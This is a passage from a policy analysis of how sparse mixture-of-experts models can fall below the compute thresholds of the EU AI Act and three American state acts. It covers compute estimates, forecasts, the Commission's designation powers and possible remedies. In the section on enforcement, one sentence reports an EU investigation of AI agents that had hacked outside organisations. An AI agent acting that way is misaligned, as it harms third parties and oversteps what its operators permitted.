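| Grok-3 | — | — | — | 4.6 × 10^26 | Both |
| Claude Opus 4 | — | — | — | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | European, probably American |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | about 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | European |
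| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^25 | Probably European |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | None before later training |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 9.4 × 10^24 | Too close to call |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 7.4 × 10^24 | Probably none |
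| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Probably none |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | None |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | estimated from chip time | about 3.7 × 10^24 | None |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | None |

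DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the European threshold. Rounding in the two published figures alone could put the estimate anywhere from 9.5 to 9.95 × 10^24, and the Commission's 30% margin is ten times as wide as the gap.

Kimi K3 would reach the threshold if trained on 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion total parameters and the same base model as GLM-5.2. It comes from the same line of designs as GLM-5, so its pre-training compute is probably similar.

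Developers of open-weight models are moving towards the European threshold. DeepSeek's largest model took about three times as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out about a year and a half earlier. At that pace, the company would reach the American threshold in about three years, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

A developer can end up below the threshold without aiming to. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of this Korean model planned to run 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, converted this into a fixed number of operations, and then chose the design that made the best use of them. Even running nonstop at their full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed less than 10^25 FLOP. A dense model trained on them would also have stayed below the threshold, so sparsity improved the model but did not help its developers avoid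 the law.

### What later training adds

The European count is cumulative, so reinforcement learning and private synthetic data come on top of the estimates in the table. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trains once on every answer, reinforcement learning increases the count by a fraction

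8R / 6D ≈ 1.33 × R/D

where R is the number of tokens in the answers and D the number of tokens in pre-training. The active parameters cancel out.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need only about 760 billion such tokens, or 2.3% of its pre-training text, to cross the European threshold, and it very likely processed more than that. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn the pre-trained model into separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate them by having the model write its own answers and adjusting those towards what the specialists would have written.

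It's unclear how much of this counts. When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, the Commission lets it leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DeepSeek could argue that the same rule covers the specialists, although they are no larger than the model that learned from them. The final model's own training counts either way. If later training took 20% of the total, as in the estimate for R1, V4-Pro's count would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

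With the same 20%, GLM-5 would reach only 8.6 × 10^24, and would need about 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to cross the threshold. Kimi K2 would need about 27 trillion, nearly twice as many as it was pre-trained on. Moonshot used a large system to generate synthetic examples of tool use, but writing text takes far less compute than training on it, so this probably did not bring Kimi K2 over the threshold.

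Developers increasingly improve open models through training after pre-training. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* relays Moonshot's observation that open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters while their developers relied on increasingly elaborate reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3, for example, improves on GLM-5.2 without a new base model. Compute counts based on pre-training alone will therefore become less reliable, especially for models within a factor of two of a threshold.

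### Closed models

Among closed models, the evidence is strongest for Grok-3. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether Grok-3 is sparse. The estimate is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 46 times the European threshold.

If Grok-3 is dense, an equally good sparse model would need a compute saving factor k of 46 to fall below the European threshold, far more than the 2 to 7 that the experiments suggest. To fall below the American threshold, it would need a k of only 4.6, and Claude Opus 4 would need only 1.5 if Epoch's speculative estimate is right. So the reply is much stronger in Europe than in the United States, where it depends on leading developers using the compute that sparsity saves to train more capable models.

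So far, sparse frontier models seem to have crossed them. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-4, reportedly a mixture of experts, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has described as a mixture of experts, at 1.6 × 10^25. Epoch estimated the compute of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 while the model was still in training.

But many of the compute estimates for closed models are circular for this purpose. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. It did this for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This method would overestimate the compute of an efficient model that reached a high score with few operations, which is the kind of model that critics worry about.

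Epoch tried to reduce this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method's estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. That is only one sparse model, and the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a dense model, was also nearly double the true figure. Still, a benchmark-based estimate of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP isn't good evidence that a sparse model crossed the European threshold.

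### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and the newest entries date from mid-2025. Only nine entries have high-precision estimates. Ten are speculative, and eight of those have no figure. Two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch believes another 22 models are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule them out.

The numbers should grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals. They worked in four steps:

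1. They projected the total compute for AI work, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they call the weighting subjective.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research and to running models.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. They let the largest model's share of each year's training compute vary between 5% and 50%.
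4. They drew models at random from each size range until they had used up its compute.

Then they counted the models above each threshold.

The forecast covers only models notable enough for Epoch's database, so it may miss some, especially smaller ones. It also includes models that developers never offer in the EU, and Kumar and Manning note that the rules could discourage companies from releasing models above the thresholds, which would make the forecast too high.

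Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection from spending on the largest training runs. It projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with conservative and aggressive estimates of 10 and 80, and that more than 200 would by 2030. Epoch counts a base model and the versions trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once.

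Both forecasts start from the supply of compute rather than the capability developers want, so they don't depend on whether the models are sparse. If sparsity lets developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, the number of models above a threshold stays roughly the same as long as developers use the spare chips for larger runs. The forecasts would be too high if developers instead decided their models were good enough and trained them with less compute.

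### Do models cluster just below a threshold?

If developers were deliberately avoiding a threshold, we would expect unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above it. Epoch's list shows no sign of a shortage just above 10^25. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including Mistral Large, whose European developer had good reason to know about the AI Act.

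This is weak evidence against avoidance, though. Epoch set out to find models above the threshold, so its list can't show whether there is an excess of models below it. The average error, a factor of 2.2, is also enough to hide a cluster, because a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily appear at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Some estimates near the threshold also depend partly on judgement. Inflection-2.5's developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch raised the estimate to 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much.

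The timing is a bigger problem. Almost everything on the list was released before the European duties began in August 2025 and California's act became law the following month. A developer might not have bothered to avoid rules that weren't yet in force.

Open-weight models are better for this test because their published parameters and token counts allow much closer estimates. Their estimated pre-training compute ranges from 2.5 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Among those with published token counts, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the threshold, at 97%. One model can't settle whether developers are avoiding the threshold, but this case is more likely a coincidence, because a developer trying to stay under a cumulative limit would leave room for later training, and DeepSeek left almost none.

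Epoch's list does not yet show an effect of sparsity at the 10^26 threshold. Only two models are above it, and the highest estimate below it is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5.

A convincing test would need the active parameters, tokens and later training compute of every large model since 2023, including closed ones.

### Which models the reply leaves out

GLM-5 is probably the best example of a model that sparsity keeps below the European threshold. If k is between 2 and 7, a dense model that performed as well would have needed 1.4 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. GLM-5 itself would stay below the threshold unless its later training used an unusual amount of compute. The same is probably true of Mistral Large 3, if Mistral trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have crossed the threshold easily as a dense model, but its later training probably brings it over even though it is sparse.

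These models perform nearly as well as the ones above the threshold. SemiAnalysis reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3 in August 2026, even though K3 has 2.6 times as many active parameters as GLM-5 and probably took more than twice as much pre-training compute.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about a quarter of the threshold's compute, yet it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when DeepSeek let it think for longer. These are DeepSeek's own results, and the model did worse on knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. Sparsity explains only part of its efficiency. Better data and training methods may explain more, since a dense model as good as V4-Flash would exceed the threshold only if k is above 4.

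All the open-weight models in the table are far below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but most of them would be below it as dense models too. Even with a k of 7, the dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take only about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training. Kimi K3 is the only released open-weight model in the table that might cross the threshold if it were dense, and only if k is above about 5. The others fall outside the American laws mainly because their developers trained them with much less compute than the largest closed models used.

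How many models the reply leaves out in Europe also depends on whether the threshold changes. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to Bertuzzi. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also fall below it.

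## Does the gap matter if a threshold is only a filter?

A compute threshold can be crude if it only selects models for closer examination, because later tests can clear the models it selected by mistake. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that the threshold missed, and sparsity causes the threshold to miss models. The AI Act gives the Commission a separate way to reach such a model. The three American state acts have no equivalent, so the argument that a threshold is only a filter is much weaker for them.

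### Selecting models and judging them

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, make the fullest case for treating a threshold as a filter. (Erben and colleagues' study has the same main title.) Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these links is loose. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well public institutions would cope.

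Heim and Koessler propose that stricter duties should be triggered by better measures of risk. Training compute is easy to calculate in advance, so it suits early duties such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. Evaluations are a better guide to risk but need a finished model, so they should come second and determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler would still let a compute threshold trigger some precautions at once, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, as long as the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary.

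Regulators in other fields also start with simple tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. Platforms of that size are worth examining, though they aren't necessarily harmful.

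Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. For example, rules against hiring discrimination should apply to the use of AI in hiring, and copyright rules should apply to every general-purpose model. The AI Act has both kinds of rule. Their argument is a good answer to Wachter's point that small models also produce bias and false information. Heim and Koessler also think Hooker's critique pays too little attention to what thresholds are for.

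### Missed models and needlessly caught ones

A threshold used as a filter can miss a model that is risky enough to deserve scrutiny, or catch one that poses little risk. Heim and Koessler treat this as a question of where to set the threshold, since a low one catches too many models and a high one misses some.

Evaluations can correct only the second error. If tests show that a needlessly caught model is harmless, the regulator can release it, and the mistake has cost some testing and paperwork. A missed model never gets that far. Let *a* be the share of risky models that exceed the threshold, and *e* the share of those that evaluations recognise as risky. The whole process then catches

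a × e

of the risky models. Even perfect evaluations (e = 1) can't raise this above *a*. If the regulator can also look for risky models below the threshold, and finds a share *d* of them, the process catches

a × e + (1 − a) × d

Suppose there are 100 risky models, 80 of them above the threshold, and evaluations identify 90% of those 80. The regulator catches 72. If the developers of ten of the 80 switch to sparse designs that perform equally well but fall below the threshold, the regulator catches only 63. If it can also find half of the risky models below the threshold, it catches 82 before the switch and 78 after it. In this invented example, finding some risky models below the threshold cuts the loss from nine models to four.

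Sparsity doesn't make a threshold catch models needlessly, because a design that needs fewer operations for the same performance can only lower a model's training compute. In principle, it could prevent a few such cases.

Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute thresholds is that they are hard to avoid, because a developer that cuts training compute normally gets a weaker model. But they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and switching from a dense to a sparse design changes the architecture. They regard efficiency gains as natural progress rather than evasion, and expect regulators to respond by updating the threshold. This view fits the evidence on why developers build sparse models, but it doesn't help a regulator that has already missed one.

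A threshold can also miss a model because of what it counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1% when they wrote. On that basis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall just below the European threshold, but it probably exceeds the threshold under the AI Act's cumulative count.

### How the AI Act works as a filter

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider that disputes this must show that its model lacks such capabilities.

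Above the threshold, the burden of proof is on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments aren't well enough supported, the Commission must reject them, and the model is treated as having systemic risk.

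A model below the threshold can still be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. One is the basic condition in Article 51, which doesn't mention compute. A model with high impact capabilities meets it regardless of how many operations its training took, and the duty to notify applies to any model that meets it. The AI Act Service Desk reads the article this way in a summary that isn't legally binding. A developer that knows its sparse model matches the best models therefore can't rely on the operation count alone. But Article 51 doesn't set a test score for high impact capabilities, so a developer could easily persuade itself that its model falls a little short.

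The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's preamble, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models the threshold captures.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. Its guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission has also published outside research on one of these criteria, a model's reach, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger,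 Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

These criteria suit sparse models well. The first is the model's number of parameters, and it isn't limited to active ones. DeepSeek-V3 therefore looks larger than Llama 3.1 405B on the first criterion, about equal on the second, and much smaller only on compute. A developer that spends a fixed compute budget on a sparse model instead of a dense one usually ends up with more parameters and more training text, so the choice that keeps the operation count down also raises the model's values on two of the first three criteria.

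The number of users may support the same conclusion, since sparse models are cheapest to run for many people. It's a poor guide to open-weight models, though, because anyone can download and run them without registering.

In Europe, then, the law can still cover a model that sparsity keeps below the threshold, but the burden of proof shifts from the developer to the Commission. The Commission also has less information about some of these models. It notes that freely licensed models can be exempt from giving technical documentation on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), unless they pose systemic risk. Most of the models that sparsity is known to keep below 10^25 FLOP are open-weight, so some of them probably qualify. The loss of information is limited, because their developers often publish detailed reports and the Commission can download the models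 and test them itself.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its pre-training and later training together took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 41% of the European threshold, and it performed close to the leading models of its day. Sparsity alone kept R1 below the threshold if an equally good dense model would have needed more than 2.4 times as much compute. The plausible range for that factor is 2 to 7, so sparsity was probably enough by itself, although DeepSeek also saved compute in other ways.

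The Commission acknowledged the problem within months. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the firm that many models probably exceeded the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. On his account, the threshold might be catching too many models and missing an important one. Regnier said that the threshold should change over time, that capability benchmarks should supplement it, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities.

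No single threshold can fix both errors. Pinsent Masons pointed out that raising the threshold would relieve the many developers above it, while lowering it would account for what DeepSeek had achieved. The Commission has kept the threshold at 10^25. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation whether or not its model met the threshold, but there is no public sign that the Commission designated R1.

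The threshold clearly failed to select R1. It is harder to judge whether the system as a whole failed, because the duties for general-purpose models began seven months after R1's release, and the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that models already on the market also got a transitional period. Even a dense R1 above the threshold would have had no enforceable duties in January 2025.

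By August 2026, R1 was 19 months old and DeepSeek had moved on to V4. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition of high impact capabilities as referring to the most advanced models at any given time, not those of 2024. On that reading, the case for designating R1 grew weaker every month. A slow regulator could therefore fail to designate a model while it was among the most advanced, and later be right not to designate it.

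### Has the Commission designated any models?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official announcement or press report of a designation under the AI Act. The Commission also doesn't seem to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. It may have made decisions it hasn't announced, and Article 52 lets it protect trade secrets in the list. A list that included a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would be the simplest proof that the second route works.

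The Commission did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well over the 45 million threshold. The designation did not depend on how OpenAI trained the model, and sparsity can't help a company avoid a threshold based on user numbers.

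The AI Office has started enforcing the AI Act with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. According to Arab48, Chinese companies also received requests, though the Commission didn't name them.

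The Commission can send these requests to any provider of general-purpose models, including those whose models fall below 10^25 FLOP. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. So the Commission has the means to find a capable sparse model that the threshold misses. It can also draw on the scientific panel, whose 60 members had first met by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

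The AI Office may not have enough staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the office's safety unit has only about 40 people and is still building its technical expertise. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement isn't at the level he would like. The unit already has to supervise the models above the threshold, and Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred of those by the end of 2028.

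The office also has other cases to handle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. A small office busy with the largest developers has a reason to put off a difficult decision about a smaller one.

### The American acts have only one way in

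The California, New York and Illinois acts make training compute part of the definition of a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model under these acts, even if it is as capable as models above the threshold, because the definitions contain no alternative test based on capability, users or parameters.

The acts do use a second measure, the developer's revenue, as an extra condition for the heaviest duties. This condition can only reduce the number of companies covered, while the European criteria in Annex XIII can add models that the threshold missed.

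A sparse model below 10^26 can still cross the threshold later, because the acts also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's yearly review of its definitions could also lead to a better test. But a new definition would apply to a whole class of models, and changing a definition takes much longer than deciding about a single model. President Biden's executive order was more flexible. According to Heim and Koessler, it required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, so an official could have changed them without new legislation.

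Ordinary liability and criminal law apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model, and Heim and Koessler say that they should. These laws partly substitute for a second route, since a developer that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful. But courts usually act after harm has occurred, and a filter is meant to find dangerous models before they cause it.

The filter reply therefore fails in principle for the American acts, because they have no other route for covering a model that the threshold misses. Sparsity has made little practical difference there so far, since nearly all the large open-weight models, including R1, would fall below 10^26 operations even if they were dense. The lack of another route will matter more once developers build sparse models whose dense equivalents would take between 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 operations. A closed model of that kind could be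 as capable as some models above the threshold, but its developer wouldn't have to publish a safety report or tell the state about a serious incident.

The American acts mostly require disclosure, so the public loses less when a threshold misses a model than it would in Europe. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. Lighter duties do not make errors less likely, however.

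### A known way under the threshold

Some critics would say that calling a threshold only a filter sets the standard too low, even in Europe. A filter has to catch most of the models it was built for, even if it doesn't have to measure risk. The preamble to the AI Act says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. A threshold that treats two equally capable models differently because one is sparse is a weaker predictor than lawmakers asked for.

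Sparsity is also a more troublesome source of error than most because developers can plan around it, unlike random error. They can calculate a sparse model's operation count before training begins, and the design doesn't reduce performance or increase costs.

Designation can't fully replace the threshold because designation comes later. The threshold can trigger duties before training starts, but designation relies mostly on evidence of what the model can do, which usually arrives after training and often after release. This delay may be tolerable for a closed model, since the developer can add safeguards to its service or withdraw it. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Commission could still require the developer to assess the risks and report incidents, but it would be too late to prevent the release. Most of the sparse models known to fall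 below the European threshold, such as GLM-5, are open-weight.

Missing a model in Europe also matters more than the word "filter" suggests, because some safeguards then don't apply to it. Crossing the threshold brings duties to reduce risks and secure the model, as well as to evaluate it. Heim and Koessler admit that the duties to reduce risks and secure the model may appear to go beyond what a compute threshold should decide, and suggest that codes of practice could adjust them to evaluation results.

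There are two good replies to these objections. The first is that the error is limited. Heim and Koessler sort models into groups that each span a factor of ten in compute, and treat the choice between groups as a matter of judgement. A twofold saving is small by that standard, though a sevenfold saving spans most of a group. The second is that a developer staying under the threshold gives up the better sparse model it could have trained with more compute. Its competitors can train with more compute, so the best models are likely to be above the threshold even if a few good ones are not.

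These replies work for a law meant mainly to identify the few most advanced models, but not for one meant to cover every model with dangerous abilities, because a model can be dangerous without being the best. For example, a model needs a certain level of skill to help an amateur make a weapon. A sparse model that reaches that level while staying below the compute threshold is just as dangerous even if a better model exists above the threshold.

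For that second purpose, the filter reply works only if the regulator examines models below the threshold and acts in time. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to do so. The reply is strongest for closed models, because a developer can still change them after a designation, and weak for open-weight models unless the Commission examines them before release. For the American acts, the reply fails as soon as a dangerous model falls below 10^26, whether because of sparsity or for any other reason.

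## What would close the gap, and at what cost?

Sparsity is one of several ways to get more capability than a model's training compute suggests, so a law that closed only this gap would leave a larger one open. The remedies range from adding a paragraph to the Commission's guidelines to testing models' capabilities. The added paragraph would take almost no effort but change little. Capability tests would treat sparse and dense models alike, but they can't trigger duties before training.

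### How big is sparsity beside the other gaps?

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the size of four other gaps. The table sets their figures beside the range for sparsity from the small-model experiments.

| Technique | Compute it can save | What the European count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No saving given; about 15% more compute brings a detectable gain | All of it |
| Reusing another model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times | The student's training, not the teacher's |
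| Expanding an existing model | 20% to 76%, or about 1.3 to 4 times | The old model's training and the new |
| Sparsity | About 2 to 7 times | All operations performed |
| More compute when the model runs | About 100 times, and 1,000 to 10,000 in maths and coding | None of it |

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it adds more than 15% to a model's training compute, so that regulators needn't track tens of thousands of small adaptations of open models. They chose 15% as the smallest increase that makes a clear difference. Chance alone moves a model's loss by about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%. Under the scaling law they use, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, rounded up to 15%. The state acts and the European count include fine-tuning without such a minimum, so lawmakers have already closed this gap.

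The Commission uses a much higher threshold for a company that modifies someone else's model. According to Pinsent Masons, its draft guidelines presumed that such a company had systemic-risk duties only if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office knew of no modification that large.

Tenfold is the upper end of the savings from reuse. That figure rests partly on reinforcement learning agents, one of which matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In a direct comparison of language models, the best student models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

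Expansion means copying a trained model's parameters into part of a larger one, which then learns faster. Most of the evidence comes from small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the 76% comes from an image model. Counting the old model's training doesn't remove this gap. In one experiment, the small model took 1% of the total compute, and the expanded model still needed about half as much compute as one trained from scratch.

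If a technique relies on operations that the count leaves out, lawmakers can add them, as the word "cumulative" does for fine-tuning. Counting more kinds of operations won't help with sparsity or much of the gain from expansion, because in those cases each operation already counted improves the model more.

Sparsity is a medium-sized gap, smaller than the best case for reuse and far smaller than the gain from extra computation when the model is used. But it is common and costs the developer little, whereas distillation requires a strong teacher model and extra computation during use makes every answer more expensive.

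### Compute spent when the model is used

A model that writes out long reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can outperform a larger model that answers at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for this, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra compute at use

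A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual compute per request gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of effective training compute, so it would perform like a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. By the same rule, switching to a sparse design is worth about as much as giving a dense model 3 to 16 times the compute per request, because both are equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 2 to 7.

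Ord's 10,000-fold example is near the limit of what developers had shown. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, but OpenAI had already demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought OpenAI's research tool based on o3 might outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the count. Under their conversion, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that spends 10^14 operations on a request, instead of the 10^11 or so that suits its size, would count as a 10^26 model. They admit this would be hard to enforce in maths and coding, where the gains are so large that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of much smaller models.

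Ord's more basic objection is that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, while one that included compute at use would depend on what people do with them. The developer of an open-weight model can't know how much compute other people will use to run it. Ord suggests a possible compromise with two tiers. The law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their later training lets them benefit from long computation. He concedes that this is more complicated and makes the rules less clear-cut.

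Ord's lower tier would also cover most of the sparse models that Europe's compute threshold now misses. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training in reasoning. The two gaps tend to occur together because a sparse model uses fewer operations per token, so it can generate more tokens with the same compute.

Lawmakers haven't taken this up. Ansari's September 2026 survey, *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American order addresses the compute used to run a model.

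### Counting sparse models differently

Z.ai's GLM-5 is a useful test for remedies aimed at sparsity itself. It took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while an equally good dense model would take 1.4 to 4.8 × 10^25. A remedy closes the gap if it makes the law treat both models the same way.

Publishing a formula for sparse models would not close the gap. If the Commission added the active-parameter rule that Erben and colleagues recommend, every developer would get roughly the same compute estimate for the same run, which would be useful. But GLM-5 would still be below the threshold and its dense equivalent above it, and there would be less room to dispute this.

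Using total parameters in the formula would overcorrect. GLM-5 stores nearly 19 times as many parameters as it uses on each token, so its compute count would rise to about 1.3 × 10^26, several times what the equally good dense model would need.

A separate trigger on total parameters would at least make clear what is being measured, and anyone can check the count for an open-weight model by downloading the file. There is precedent for this, as parameters come first among the criteria for designation, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a draft law by Chinese scholars that would cover models above a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use.

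A threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover GLM-5, which has 744 billion. Its dense equivalent would have only 80 to 280 billion if trained on the same text, but it would already exceed the compute threshold. The parameter threshold would hardly ever affect dense models, because a dense model with 500 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after training on 3.3 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers now use.

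Stored parameters are a poor guide to performance. The parameter threshold would catch the Korean model A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters but took only about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It would miss DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion but matches some leading closed models on reasoning in DeepSeek's own tests. A developer near the threshold could also remove some experts to get under it, with little loss in performance.

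The remaining option is a multiplier. For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos would divide the threshold by the saving, lowering it to 10^24 FLOP in Europe. The same method would lower the threshold for sparse models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the saving is twofold and about 1.4 × 10^24 if it is sevenfold. GLM-5 would be covered either way, like its dense equivalent.

A multiplier can close the gap, but its size would determine how many models it covers. Of the eight open-weight sparse models that seem to have used less than 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, a multiplier of 2 would put four over that threshold, and a multiplier of 7 would put all eight over it. The saving also varies with how sparse the model is, so a single multiplier would overcorrect for mildly sparse models, while a sliding scale would lead to disputes over every design.

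Singling out sparsity may also be unfair, because better training data can save as much compute as a sparse design and nobody proposes a multiplier for that. A law that penalised only sparsity would push developers towards designs that use more chips and electricity for the same result.

### Similar or greater performance

An early draft of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered efficient models of every kind. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the draft, which included any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft would have used common benchmarks to compare performance.

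Under that wording, a sparse model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have been covered if it matched the performance of a dense one trained with just over 10^26. The drafters didn't need to mention sparsity or estimate how much compute it saves.

The fixed year was a serious weakness. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimates, a developer in 2027 could match the 2024 standard with 5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^24 operations. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, that is about $500,000 to $4 million of chip time. The bill would have covered a handful of large companies at first, and later university laboratories whose models were unremarkable by then. A standard that moved with the best current models would avoid this, but developers would find it harder to predict.

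The final bill replaced the phrase with a cost test. It covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Pistillo and Villalobos record the change without giving a reason, but the new wording protected small developers and gave everyone a number they could calculate in advance.

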